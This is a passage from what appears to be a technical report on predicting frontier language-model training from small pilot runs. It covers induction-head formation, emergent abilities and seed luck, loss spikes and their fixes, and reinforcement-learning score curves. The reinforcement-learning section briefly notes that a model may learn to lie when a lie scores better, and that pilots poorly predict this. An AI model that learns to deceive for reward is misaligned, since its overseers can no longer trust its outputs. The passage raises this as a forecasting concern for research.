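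This is strong evidence about the last step before an ability appears. But neighboring checkpoints are at most 1,000 steps apart, and the rest of the network was already almost as well trained as it would be at the jump. The same patterns might have no effect in a much earlier checkpoint, where other parts of the network may not have formed yet either.

Experiments on artificial tasks suggest why the timing is random. In one, Baherwani and colleagues trained a small transformer to compute each output bit from three particular bits of a 16-bit input. The model learned the output bits one at a time, and their order and timing varied between seeds. When the researchers pushed the attention towards the right positions, the model learned the task almost immediately. Models with more heads also did better, and the researchers suggest that each head searches independently for a useful pattern.

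A simple version of this idea explains both the randomness and the effect of size. Suppose each of H heads has the same small chance r of finding the pattern at every step. The average time until one of them finds it is about

1 / (r · H)

and the standard deviation is equally large. If a pilot needs 100,000 steps on average, a model with ten times as many heads needs 10,000. In a run of 143,000 steps, 24 percent of pilots would never find the pattern, while the larger model would almost always find it. Real models are more complicated. Adding layers, for example, made the artificial task harder to learn.

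The results also exaggerate how randomly a whole structure forms, because they depend on single prompts. Baherwani and colleagues found that one model can learn to answer different prompts for the same task at different times, even when it uses many of the same heads for them. Averaging over many prompts might give a more consistent estimate of when the structure forms.

These experiments also don't show that the trend towards earlier learning continues at the frontier. Their largest model has 410 million parameters, about the size at which Tigges and colleagues stopped seeing faster learning on the name task. Beyond that size, simple abilities may stop appearing earlier, while harder ones may keep appearing earlier because larger models reach low losses sooner.

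### When a structure forms earlier than in the pilots

Suppose a pilot forms a structure at step 100,000 of 143,000, and the target run forms it at step 10,000 of the same number. The pilot has 43,000 steps left to build on it, and the target has 133,000. Later structures often depend on earlier ones, as the name task depends on induction heads. A pilot that ends soon after a structure forms therefore shows the structure but little of what a model can later do with it, and a pilot that never forms the structure shows neither.

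The time at which a structure forms in a pilot run is therefore a poor reason for a safety researcher to delay inspecting the target run. Saving extra checkpoints early in training is an easy precaution, and without them a researcher may miss the structure's formation entirely. For example, OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model, already has at least five induction heads at its first published checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens.

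Changes to the training data can also affect when structures form. When Baherwani and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models on synthetic data before ordinary text, the models tended to learn to complete repeated words earlier, but they did not tend to learn to continue numbered lists any earlier. The study used only four seeds, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, shows how much timing can differ between recipes even when size is similar. Xu compared OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, with Pythia and OLMo models of 1 billion parameters. Xu examined ten checkpoints of each model, and the table gives the first that had at least three strong induction heads.

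| Model | Updates | Tokens | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3,000 | 6 billion | 2.1% |
| OLMo 1B | 11,000 | 23 billion | 0.8% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5,000 | 20 billion | 0.4% |

Induction heads don't form at the same time in all the models on any of the three clocks. The measured times are upper limits, because the heads formed sometime between two checkpoints. OLMoE has no earlier checkpoint, so its heads could have formed as early as Pythia's. OLMo's formed later than Pythia's, since OLMo still had fewer than three at 10 billion tokens. Pythia and OLMo process about the same number of tokens per update, so the formula for induction heads doesn't explain the difference. But the formula predicts when heads start to form, and OLMo's may have started at about the same time as Pythia's and then strengthened more slowly.

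Xu also tracked attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text. At least half of all heads were sinks by 264 billion tokens in OLMo and 419 billion in OLMoE, which is 11 and 21 times as many tokens as the induction heads took to form. The share of sinks jumped from 7 to 70 percent between two checkpoints in OLMo but rose gradually in OLMoE, although Xu lists the same training data for both. The jump may have been more gradual than it looks, because the two checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half of Pythia's entire run.

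A researcher who correctly predicts when induction heads will form still won't know which heads will matter later. In all three models, only about a third of the heads that were induction heads at formation or at the end of training were induction heads at both points. OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads had almost completely lost the behavior by the end of training. If researchers chose which heads to monitor at formation, they would have to repeat the search as the run continued.

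The target run's own checkpoints may give some warning that a head is about to specialize. Xu measured how many independent directions a head's output uses. In Pythia's strongest induction head, this number rose from 2.6 to 27 by about 0.5 billion tokens. The induction behavior was still very weak at 1 billion tokens and was strong at the next checkpoint, at 6 billion. The number was also high at or before formation in the other nine induction heads Xu examined. But it also rises in heads that go on to do other things, so researchers can use it to choose which heads to watch but not to predict what those heads will do.

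## Can a large run acquire a structure that its pilots lacked?

A large run can acquire a skill that none of its pilots had, and probably the mechanism behind it too. How much warning the pilots give depends on why they lacked the skill. They may have been too small to learn it, or able to learn it but unlikely to. These cases are hard to tell apart because most researchers train only one model at each size. For years, the debate was about whether sudden gains in larger models were real.

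### Thresholds or harsh scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters, and needed 175 billion for four and five digits. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat guessing at 540 billion parameters, so a larger model of the same general type was enough.

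*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that harsh scoring creates most of these jumps, as it did in the earlier example of 20-step math problems. If a model's chance of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right rises from 0.5 to 0.9, its accuracy on whole answers rises from 3 to 59 percent, while the expected number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 0.5. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting errors, the jumps became smooth trends. They also wrote many more test problems and found that small models that had appeared to score zero were slightly above chance. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under exact-match or multiple-choice scoring.

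If this explained every case, a developer could always find a smoother score on which small pilots show progress, but a smooth score can improve without the ability improving. Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score for some of their tests. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones (1 for the right option and 0 for the rest). On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option averages 1.5. A model that gives each option 25 percent gets 0.75, which is better, although it is no better at identifying the right answer.

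*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* raises the same concern about the Brier score. It instead tracks the probability of the right option, another continuous measure. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, this probability stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* also reports jumps under continuous scores, on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Harsh scoring therefore explains some reported jumps but not all, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* also concludes.

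### Two clusters of runs

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) offer a third explanation, that each run either learns the skill or doesn't, and the probability of learning it changes gradually with scale. To test this, they trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in random seed.

In one task, Zhao and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote their answers backwards and received hints about digit positions, both of which make a general method easier to learn. The researchers trained 200 seeds at each size. They varied the number of attention heads per layer from 1 to 12 in six-layer models, and the number of layers from 1 to 12 in models with eight heads per layer. In a second task, with 250 seeds per size, the models learned to count from one number to another.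 Training sequences had up to 30 numbers and test sequences had 60.

At many sizes the accuracies fell into two clusters, one high and one low, which is a bimodal outcome. If s is the share of successful runs, m is their average accuracy and f is the average accuracy of the others, then

average accuracy = s · m + (1 − s) · f

Suppose successful runs average 90 percent accuracy and the others 5 percent. When the share of successful runs, s, rises from 0.4 to 0.6, average accuracy rises only from 39 to 56 percent, but the most common accuracy jumps from about 5 to about 90 percent. Similarly, in the addition models, the share of runs above 20 percent accuracy mostly rose gradually with size, as did the average accuracy of those runs, while the most common accuracy jumped.

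Training one model per size gives a single draw from each size's distribution of scores across seeds. With the same data and hyperparameters, Zhao and colleagues could pick seeds whose scores improved smoothly with size and others whose scores jumped. Using the same seed number at every size doesn't help, because it produces unrelated initial weights in models of different sizes.

Exact-match scoring could have created the clusters, so the researchers also used a continuous measure, the loss on each answer's worst token. Averaging the loss over all tokens would have hidden the rare mistakes that make a long answer wrong. The addition models still formed two clusters. The evidence from counting is weaker because the failed runs formed a broad bump instead of a distinct cluster.

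Highly successful addition models appeared abruptly as model size increased. They first appeared at three layers in models with eight heads per layer, and at two heads per layer in models with six layers. Zhao and colleagues interpret these as the smallest sizes at which any seed can learn the skill. Most seeds began to succeed only at larger sizes, so a developer with one run per size would probably put the threshold too high. In counting, one-layer models of any width were nearly perfect on the sequence lengths they had trained on but never handled longer ones.

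An estimate of minimum capacity depends on the number of seeds. If one run in 1,000 learned a skill, 200 runs would probably include no successes. The estimate may also depend on training length and data, which Zhao and colleagues held fixed in these experiments.

More scale doesn't always make success more likely. As the counting models grew wider, their average accuracy fell and then rose. Among runs that scored above 50 percent, accuracy kept improving with width, so the average fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded. A developer who had only the narrower models would have wrongly predicted that accuracy would keep falling.

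### Multiple-choice questions and grammar

Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with two trained models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights, then trained the whole model further on different mixes of news text and MMLU questions. They report 80 reinitializations for each mix, although some results for the larger model come from only 20.

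When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the mix, most of the smaller models scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10 percent, the scores formed two clusters, one still near zero and the other at 25 percent (the level of guessing) or above. Above 20 percent, all 80 models scored around 25 percent or better. The larger model scored that well with every seed on the 10 percent mix.

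The loss on the MMLU answers also had two peaks, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). The models' ordinary training loss had one smooth peak, so it did not show the difference.

These success rates can't be used as estimates for a frontier pretraining run. The two clusters differed mainly in whether a model had learned the answer format, which is a much simpler skill than answering exam questions. The larger model also made five passes over the data and the smaller one only two, so the larger model's greater reliability may not be due to size alone. All the runs shared most of their starting weights, which probably made them more alike than independent runs would be. On the other hand, replacing a trained model's last layer forces it to relearn something that ordinary pretraining doesn't remove.

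Fully repeated pretraining runs split into distinct groups in some studies but not in others. Madaan and colleagues' ten 7-billion-parameter models showed no sign of two clusters on the benchmarks examined earlier, but those benchmarks mix many skills. Baherwani and colleagues found that the smaller Pythia seeds did split into successes and failures on a copying task, and they traced the successes to particular attention patterns. Zhao and colleagues measured only behavior, so their clusters don't prove that the failed models lacked the mechanism entirely.

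Zhao and colleagues also trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" should become "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", which moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. Moving the first auxiliary verb instead produces an ungrammatical question. All the questions in the training data fitted both rules, but other sentences could favor one rule or the other.

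When 90 percent of those other sentences favored the correct rule, three-layer models scored around 70 percent on sentences that distinguish the rules, because they applied neither rule consistently. Six-layer models were individually more consistent but differed more from one another. Most scored 100 percent, but some scored zero. Ordinary tests would not have revealed this difference, because both rules give nearly perfect scores on sentences like those in the training data.

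### What the pilots can show about one frontier run

If all the pilots are below the minimum capacity for an ability, every run fails regardless of the number of seeds, and the failures contain no information about the size at which runs would start to succeed. The developer has to train larger pilots or make the ability easier to learn or to show. Van Adrichem and colleagues did the latter by giving small models hints. Another method is to fine-tune small models on the task itself, which shifts the point at which the ability appears toward weaker models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers have used the size of this shift to predict whether an ability would appear in models with up to four times as much compute. The gap between most pilots and a frontier run is much larger. Both methods also require someone to name the ability in advance.

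Pilots in the transition, where some seeds succeed and others fail, do give a warning, but it is easy to miss. If 5 percent of pilots learn a skill, a developer with three seeds has an 86 percent chance of seeing no success, and one with 20 seeds still has a 36 percent chance. Averaging also hides the warning, because one run at 90 percent accuracy and 19 at zero average 4.5 percent, which looks like a weak ability in all 20. Developers should therefore look at each pilot separately. Even a lone success is important because it proves that the recipe can produce the skill and gives researchers a small model in which to study the mechanism before the target run begins.

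If the target run is well above the transition, almost every seed at its scale would learn the skill, even though most or all of the pilots did not. A forecast based on the majority of pilots would then almost certainly be wrong, and nearly all of the error would come from the difference in scale rather than in seed.

The target run may also fall in the transition, where some seeds acquire the structure and others don't. Researchers could then know the exact probability of success and still not know whether this run will succeed. The run's own checkpoints may help if researchers already know which structures form first. In 30 small transformers with identical settings, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) used the formation of a previous-token head to predict when each seed would develop induction, typically 975 steps ahead. But this method works only for abilities with a known precursor,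 and a new ability at the frontier may not have one.

### Three pilot sizes and one forecast

Suppose a developer trains 20 seeds at each of three sizes, with relative compute of 1, 10 and 100. The number of successful runs is 1, 3 and 6. The target run will use 100,000 units of compute, or 1,000 times as much as the largest pilots. The developer fits an S-shaped curve for the probability of success:

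P(success) = c · σ(a + b · log₁₀ C)

Here C is compute, σ rises from 0 to 1, a sets the curve's position, and b sets its steepness. The ceiling c is the success rate at very large scale, which is 1 if every sufficiently large model learns the skill. The table compares four curves with the observed counts.

| Curve | Expected successes out of 20 at C = 1, 10 and 100 | Probability of success for the target run |
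|---|---|---|
| Best fit with c = 1 (b = 1.0) | 1.1, 2.8, 6.1 | 90% |
| Steeper (b = 1.8) | 0.3, 1.9, 7.8 | 99% |
| Shallower (b = 0.3) | 2.5, 3.3, 4.2 | 39% |
| Ceiling of one half (c = 0.5, b = 1.3) | 1.0, 2.9, 6.0 | 49% |

A standard test at the 5 percent level would reject none of these curves, so the 60 pilots are compatible with probabilities from 39 to 99 percent. The curve with a ceiling fits slightly better than the others. A ceiling is also realistic, because the data may support two different solutions, as in the grammar experiment, where some models learned the wrong rule even when all the other sentences favored the correct one.

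More seeds would solve only part of the problem. With 80 seeds at each size and the same proportions of successes, the developer could reject the steeper and shallower curves but could not rule out either the best-fitting curve or the one with a ceiling. Larger pilots would be more informative. At ten times the compute of the largest pilots, these two curves predict about 11 and 8 successes out of 20, which are still hard to distinguish. At 100 times, they predict about 15 and 10.

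All four curves also assume that every increase in scale makes success more likely. The dip in the counting experiment shows that this assumption can be false.

### Does scale remove the luck?

A developer could reply that luck matters mainly in small models, so a frontier run should be more predictable than its pilots. This reply has good theoretical support. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of odd-or-even task as Michaud and colleagues, in which only k of n input bits determine the answer. Fewer than k of those bits give no information about the answer. Each hidden unit starts with different random weights, and a few lucky units find the right bits with much less data than the rest. A wider network has more units, so it is more likely to contain a lucky one.

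They prove a limit on what noisy gradient training can achieve. For at least one choice of the relevant bits, and leaving out logarithmic factors,

P(success) ≤ 2 · r · T · m / (number of ways to choose k bits from n)

where r is the number of parameters, T is the number of updates and m is the number of examples behind each update. If 10 of 100 bits matter, there are 1.7 × 10¹³ possible choices. A network with 100,000 parameters that makes 10,000 updates on 1,000 examples each could succeed at most about 12 percent of the time. Doubling the parameters, the updates or the examples doubles this limit. The formula gives only an upper limit, but experiments with 50 runs per setting showed the same kind of trade-off. Wider networks succeeded with less data, and more data allowed narrower networks to succeed.

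If a wide network behaves like many independent searches, as in the earlier example of attention heads, reliability can rise quickly with width, but only if each search has some chance of success. The one-layer counting models had no chance on longer sequences, so making them wider didn't help. Extra searches also don't determine which of two workable rules a model will learn, and the larger grammar models varied more in the rule they learned than the smaller ones did.

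The reply also applies only to a fixed skill, and larger models start to learn new skills as the old ones become reliable. In Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, copying was already reliable at 160 million parameters, but most seeds still couldn't do the name task at around 124 million. A researcher who tested only copying would have concluded that luck no longer mattered at roughly this size.

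Whether luck matters less overall depends on how quickly new skills enter the transition and how much more compute they need to complete it. On the best-fitting curve in the example above, the success rate takes 4.4 tenfold increases in compute to rise from 10 to 90 percent. If ten new skills reached the 10 percent point with every tenfold increase, about 44 would be in the transition at any scale. Nobody has measured either number for frontier models, so the true count could be much smaller or larger. But small pilots are least likely to have shown the skills that are in transition at the frontier, and the target run's seed still matters for those skills.

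## Which training failures appear only at large scale?

All the forecasts discussed so far assume that the target run trains properly to the end. Some large runs fail, even when smaller versions of the same model trained without trouble. But few of these failures are clearly unique to large models. Researchers have reproduced several in small models by training them under harsher conditions than a developer would normally choose.

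### Spikes and divergence

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss. After a narrow spike, the loss returns to its earlier path within a few steps. If it keeps rising or never comes back down, the run has diverged, and the developer usually has to restart it from an earlier checkpoint. Google saw about 20 spikes while training PaLM. According to *COPUS* (2026), Google recovered by going back about 100 steps and skipping the batch of data that had triggered the spike.

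The simplest cause of a spike is an update that is too large. Suppose the loss near a minimum is ½cx², where x is the distance from the bottom of a valley and c is how sharply its sides curve. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

x(new) = (1 − ηc) · x

If the learning rate η times the curvature c is between 0 and 2, each step moves the weight closer to the minimum. If ηc is 2.5, an offset of x from the minimum becomes −1.5x and then 2.25x, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it. A learning rate that has worked for weeks can therefore become too high when the weights move into a region of higher curvature. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) works through a similar example with two weights, but treats the mechanism behind spikes in large runs as an open question.

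### Reproducing large-model failures in small models

In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied two slower failures that other teams had seen in large models but not in small ones with the same hyperparameters.

One such failure begins in the attention heads. A head compares the lists of numbers for two tokens to produce an attention logit, and its attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of these logits. If the numbers in both lists grow tenfold, the logits grow a hundredfold. A token whose logit is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times as much attention, so a head with very large logits attends almost entirely to one token. This happened in an image model with 22 billion parameters. Its developers solved the problem by rescaling both lists to a standard size before comparing them, a technique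 now known as QK-norm.

The other failure affects the output logits y, which the final layer converts into probabilities:

p(token) = e^y / Z, where Z is the sum of e^y over all tokens

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss doesn't stop all the logits from drifting together. Google encountered this drift while training PaLM and added a small penalty, called the z-loss, proportional to (log Z)², where Z is the sum of the exponentiated logits.

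Wortsman and colleagues trained small models at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. Both the attention failure and the divergence of output logits appeared at high learning rates, and the remedies used in large models also worked in the small ones. The output logits diverged even in a model with 2.4 million parameters. Without QK-norm, larger models diverged at lower learning rates. The attention failure had looked like a problem of size because only large models were past the threshold at the learning rates developers normally use. Models trained with µP still needed QK-norm at high learning rates.

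They then predicted a failure. At each learning rate, they recorded the largest attention logit after 2,000 steps and fitted a curve to its growth with model size. Every run with a logit above 10,000 had diverged, and the curve for a learning rate of 0.01 crossed that value at the next size, 4.8 billion parameters. They trained that model without QK-norm, and it diverged, with its largest logit close to the predicted value.

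"Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities" also predicted a failure that causes no loss spike. When Adam divides a gradient by its typical size, it adds a constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, to the divisor to prevent division by zero. As models and learning rates grew, the gradients shrank towards ε. When the typical size equals ε, the update is half as large as it should be, and when the typical size is a tenth of ε, the update is one eleventh as large. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3. Without the gradient measurements, a developer might have concluded that the scaling law itself changes at larger sizes.

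### Pilots under harsher conditions

Pilots that follow the target's scaling recipe are best for forecasting loss, but they can be too far from a failure threshold to reveal the failure. Running a pilot with a deliberately excessive learning rate can show which internal quantity goes wrong and at what value, though it is useless for forecasting the target's loss. Ordinary pilots can then show how fast that quantity grows with scale. Wortsman and colleagues needed information from both kinds of pilot to predict the divergence at 4.8 billion parameters.

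A short pilot can also miss failures that appear only late in training. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) trained 404-million-parameter models on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times the compute-optimal amount. Two runs with different learning rates had nearly identical losses for most of training, but then the loss of the run with the higher rate began to rise and did not recover. A pilot of compute-optimal length would have ended long before that rise.

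Chen and colleagues trace these late failures to drift in the output logits, which would be harmless if computers stored numbers exactly. In a common 16-bit format, neighboring numbers are 0.008 apart just above 1 but 0.5 apart around 100. If the logits drift to around 100, two tokens whose logits differ by 0.2 can be rounded to the same value, although one should be 22 percent more likely than the other. In models with 28 million parameters, the run with the lowest precision in the final layer diverged first, one with mixed precision diverged later, and one with 32-bit precision stayed stable. Lowering the precision of a pilot run can therefore make such a failure appear earlier.

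Some failures may occur only in deep models or particular architectures. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that loss spikes never occurred in models with fewer than 10 layers, became more likely with depth, and appeared with several data orders. In the fifty PolyPythias runs, the two outliers with loss spikes were both at the largest model size. In mixture-of-experts models, the part of the network that assigns tokens to experts can stop using some experts, a failure called expert collapse. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes preliminary experiments in which collapse began only after about 450 billion tokens.

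The best candidate for a failure that smaller models could not have revealed is in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which describes an Nvidia model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. The model mostly followed the recipe of a smaller one, Super, but its training diverged twice. Nvidia traced the first divergence, at about 8 trillion tokens, to a reduction in numerical precision and fixed it by restoring the old precision. Nvidia never found the cause of the second, at about 16 trillion tokens, but avoided it by going back to 15 trillion and immediately starting to lower the learning rate. It also cut the planned length of the run to 20 trillion tokens.

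When Nvidia looked for the cause, it found that the values passed between Ultra's early layers had started growing at about 7.5 trillion tokens and spiked sharply at about 11 trillion. In the smaller models Super and Nano, the same values had risen, fallen and then settled. The smaller models therefore showed no sign of the problem, but Ultra's own measurements did, about 5 trillion tokens before the second divergence. Because the cause is unknown, it is unclear whether a harsher pilot would have reproduced the problem.

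### Marin's 32-billion-parameter run

Marin trained its 32B model in 2025, before the Delphi suite, by scaling up a recipe that had worked at 8 billion parameters. It reused the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and most of the data, and adjusted the peak learning rate. The larger model's loss spiked much more often but recovered quickly each time. Some outside researchers told Marin the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes were acceptable. The instability worsened between steps 70,000 and 80,000, after more than 2 trillion tokens, and by step 80,000 the spikes had become unavoidable.

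Marin first suspected that occasional oversized updates were causing the spikes, since large gradients often came just before them. It tried several fixes that didn't change the architecture.

| Step | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56,400 | Cut the limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.2 | Spikes continued |
| 72,200 | Shrank unusually large updates | Spikes continued, perhaps less severely |
| Before 80,000 | Skipped unusually large updates | Spikes continued |
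| Restart from 80,000 | Rebuilt the optimizer's running averages | Stable for a few thousand steps, then spikes |
| Restart from 80,000 | Switched to another optimizer, Muon | Spiked slightly later, then the loss kept rising |
| Restart from 80,000 | Added QK-norm to the attention layers | Loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared |

Marin concluded, on good evidence, that the problem lay in the attention layers. Drifting output logits were an unlikely cause because the recipe already included the z-loss, and a restart with a rebuilt optimizer state but the old attention layers had failed. The final restart also included a new warm-up of the learning rate, but 1,000 steps of warm-up would hardly explain why the spikes did not return over the next 2.7 trillion tokens.

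Marin considered QK-norm before the run but left it out because the 8B model and a 70B trial had both been stable without it. The 70B trial shows that size alone doesn't determine whether a run fails. Marin notes that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without QK-norm, and suspects that better-tuned hyperparameters might have kept the run stable. Wortsman and colleagues' experiments suggest a test that takes less compute than a 70B trial, which is to raise the 8B model's learning rate until training fails and see how close the planned recipe comes to that point.

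### A run without spikes

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, that trained on 17 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The report credits several parts of the design with stabilizing training, including QK-norm, gates that scale the output of each attention layer, and a new method for spreading tokens evenly across experts.

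The smooth loss curve belongs to the run that succeeded. In the first few attempts, the experts collapsed and the loss stopped improving. Lowering the learning rate and two other targeted changes helped only for a while. Short of time, the team made six changes at once:

- the new balancing method
- 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic
- the z-loss
- a penalty for uneven use of experts within a sequence
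- six ordinary layers before the first expert layer instead of three
- a rule that tokens can't attend to other documents

The next run was stable, but nobody knows which changes were responsible. The z-loss can't have helped at first, because a bug had set it to zero. The team switched the z-loss on partway through the run, after noticing that the output logits were growing. They used a hundredth of the planned strength because larger values destabilized the model.

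Two smaller Trinity models, with 6 and 26 billion parameters, had served as pilots and also trained without spikes. But Trinity Large used a smaller share of its experts for each token (4 of 256, compared with 8 of 128 in the pilots), so its early failures could have come from that as much as from its larger size.

### Restarts and discarded attempts

*K2-Horizon* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of what developers discard. It covers six models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi. It counts a spike whenever the loss exceeds its recent median by more than five times its typical fluctuation, and a rollback whenever training restarts from a point more than 250 steps earlier. The table leaves out the smallest model, which had a different learning-rate schedule.

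| Model | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per trillion tokens | Share of spikes in discarded attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7B | 1 | 0.05 | 0.4% |
| 7B | 43 | 2.0 | 21% |
| 32B | 13 | 0.6 | 5% |
| 36B (4B active) | 5 | 0.2 | 9% |
| 375B (23B active), first phase | 29 | 4.1 | 69% |
| 375B (23B active), second phase | 11 | 1.4 | 35% |

The largest model was the least stable in its first phase. However, the 7B model needed more than three times as many rollbacks as the 32B model, even though both saw the same data in the same order. Each size was trained only once, so the difference may be due to chance.

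After rescaling, the loss curves of the four smaller models in the table nearly coincide. The 32B run used about 200 times the compute of the largest Celerity run, which makes this the largest public demonstration of loss-curve collapse. But the comparison includes only the attempts that led to the final models, so the curves don't show the 7B model's 43 rollbacks.

Rollbacks also change what a forecast has to predict. Near step 199,555 of its first phase, the 375B model's loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18. The team restarted from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there again. Only a rollback to step 196,000 got the run past that point. A forecast from untroubled pilots treats the target run as a single draw, so it doesn't account for the repeated attempts that produced the final model.

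A developer can build responses to loss spikes into the training recipe. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that rollbacks alone didn't keep spikes from returning, so its developers built a system that also changes how training continues. After a spike, the system does a short rollback and then, for a while, uses slightly older weights to choose the experts for each token. Pilots can include the same rule, but a pilot without spikes doesn't test it.

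### Forecasts after a repair

Marin added QK-norm to its 32B model two fifths of the way through training, so the run no longer followed the 8B recipe. Marin had not changed the attention layers at that point in any of its pilots. It also changed the batch size twice because of the available hardware, and abandoned its first attempt at the final stage of training after finding GSM8K test questions in the training data. The second attempt used different math data and a better shuffling method.

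A mid-run repair affects some forecasts more than others. Marin's loss recovered from the switch to QK-norm within about 0.2 percent of the run's total tokens, so a loss forecast might still have been nearly right. A forecast of when attention patterns form would be much less reliable, because the heads had to adapt to a new way of comparing tokens long after most of them had taken shape. The developer can check for lasting effects by making the same repair in small pilots, after the same fraction of training, and comparing them with pilots that had QK-norm from the start. Similar results would suggest that the repair had little lasting effect, at least at that size.

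To judge whether a forecast still applies, outsiders need the dated forecast, the original training recipe, and a log of every later change, including the training step at which it was made and the reason for it. With checkpoints from just before and after each change, they could test whether the predicted ability or structure changed too. They also need records of failed starts and discarded attempts, because Trinity Large's loss curve alone doesn't show the earlier collapses.

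Loss records can also miss failures. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 60 and 180 billion parameters whose lower-layer experts gradually stopped contributing. Training loss, validation loss and the usual measures of expert balance all looked normal, yet switching off every selectable expert in those layers barely affected the models. Logging attention logits, expert weights and the size of the values passed between layers would help others find such problems.

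The K2-Horizon release comes close to this standard. It includes 380 checkpoints, logs of 58 training runs, the training data and the code. Few developers release this much, even among those who publish their models' weights.

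## Do pilots predict what reinforcement learning does to a model?

After pretraining, frontier models go through a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores their attempts at tasks. Early results can predict fairly well how the scores will rise. They predict less well which dispositions the model develops, such as whether it stays honest when a lie would score better, because many different dispositions can lead to the same score.

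### The model writes its own training data

In pretraining, the text stays the same whatever the model predicts. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it has written itself. A common method called GRPO has the model answer each prompt several times and compares the results:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

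In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and gives 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a model attempts a problem in groups of 16, a group in which every attempt fails gives it no usable feedback. This happens in 85 percent of groups for a small model that solves the problem 1 percent of the time, but in only 19 percent for a larger model that solves it 10 percent of the time. The larger model gets usable feedback more than five times as often, so it may improve quickly on tasks where a small pilot makes no progress.

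Small differences can also grow. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for the probability p that the model gives a particular answer. In simplified form, each update changes it by

change in p = η · p · f + noise

Here η is the learning rate. The factor f depends on the rewards of all the answers the model currently gives, and on how strongly training on each of them affects this one. Since f is multiplied by p, a common answer gains more than a rare one with the same f. The research group Geodesic illustrates this "rich-get-richer" dynamic in a toy model of how the starting model shapes reinforcement learning.

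The noise matters most for rare behavior. If a model does something in one of every 1,000 answers and each update uses 64 answers, the behavior turns up in about one update in 16. How its first few appearances happen to score may determine whether it spreads or disappears. Unlike in pretraining, the random seed also affects which answers the model writes, so two runs with the same starting model and prompts can train on different text.

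### Forecasting scores

Scores on tasks with a clear right answer often rise in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces a 2024 OpenAI chart that shows this trend in the o1 model's accuracy on a mathematics competition. Microsoft's June 2026 report on MAI-Thinking-1 also describes log-linear gains.

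The line has to bend eventually, since no model can score above 100 percent. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve instead:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning and A is the ceiling. C is compute, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. Suppose R₀ is 0, A is 80 percent, B is 0.5 and C_mid is 1. Pilots at 0.1, 1 and 10 units of compute then score 19, 40 and 61 percent, which looks like a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Extending that line predicts 82 percent at 100 units and an impossible 102 percent at 1,000 units. The S-curve predicts 73 and 78 percent.

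Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in their experiments. With stable recipes, they could extend the performance curve from the early part of a run to the rest of it, including in one run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Some recipe choices changed the performance ceiling and others mainly changed how fast the model approached it, so the recipe that leads in a short pilot can fall behind in a long run. These results are good evidence that the start of a run predicts the rest, but weaker evidence that a small model's curve predicts a large model's, because the ceiling may depend on what the model learned in pretraining.

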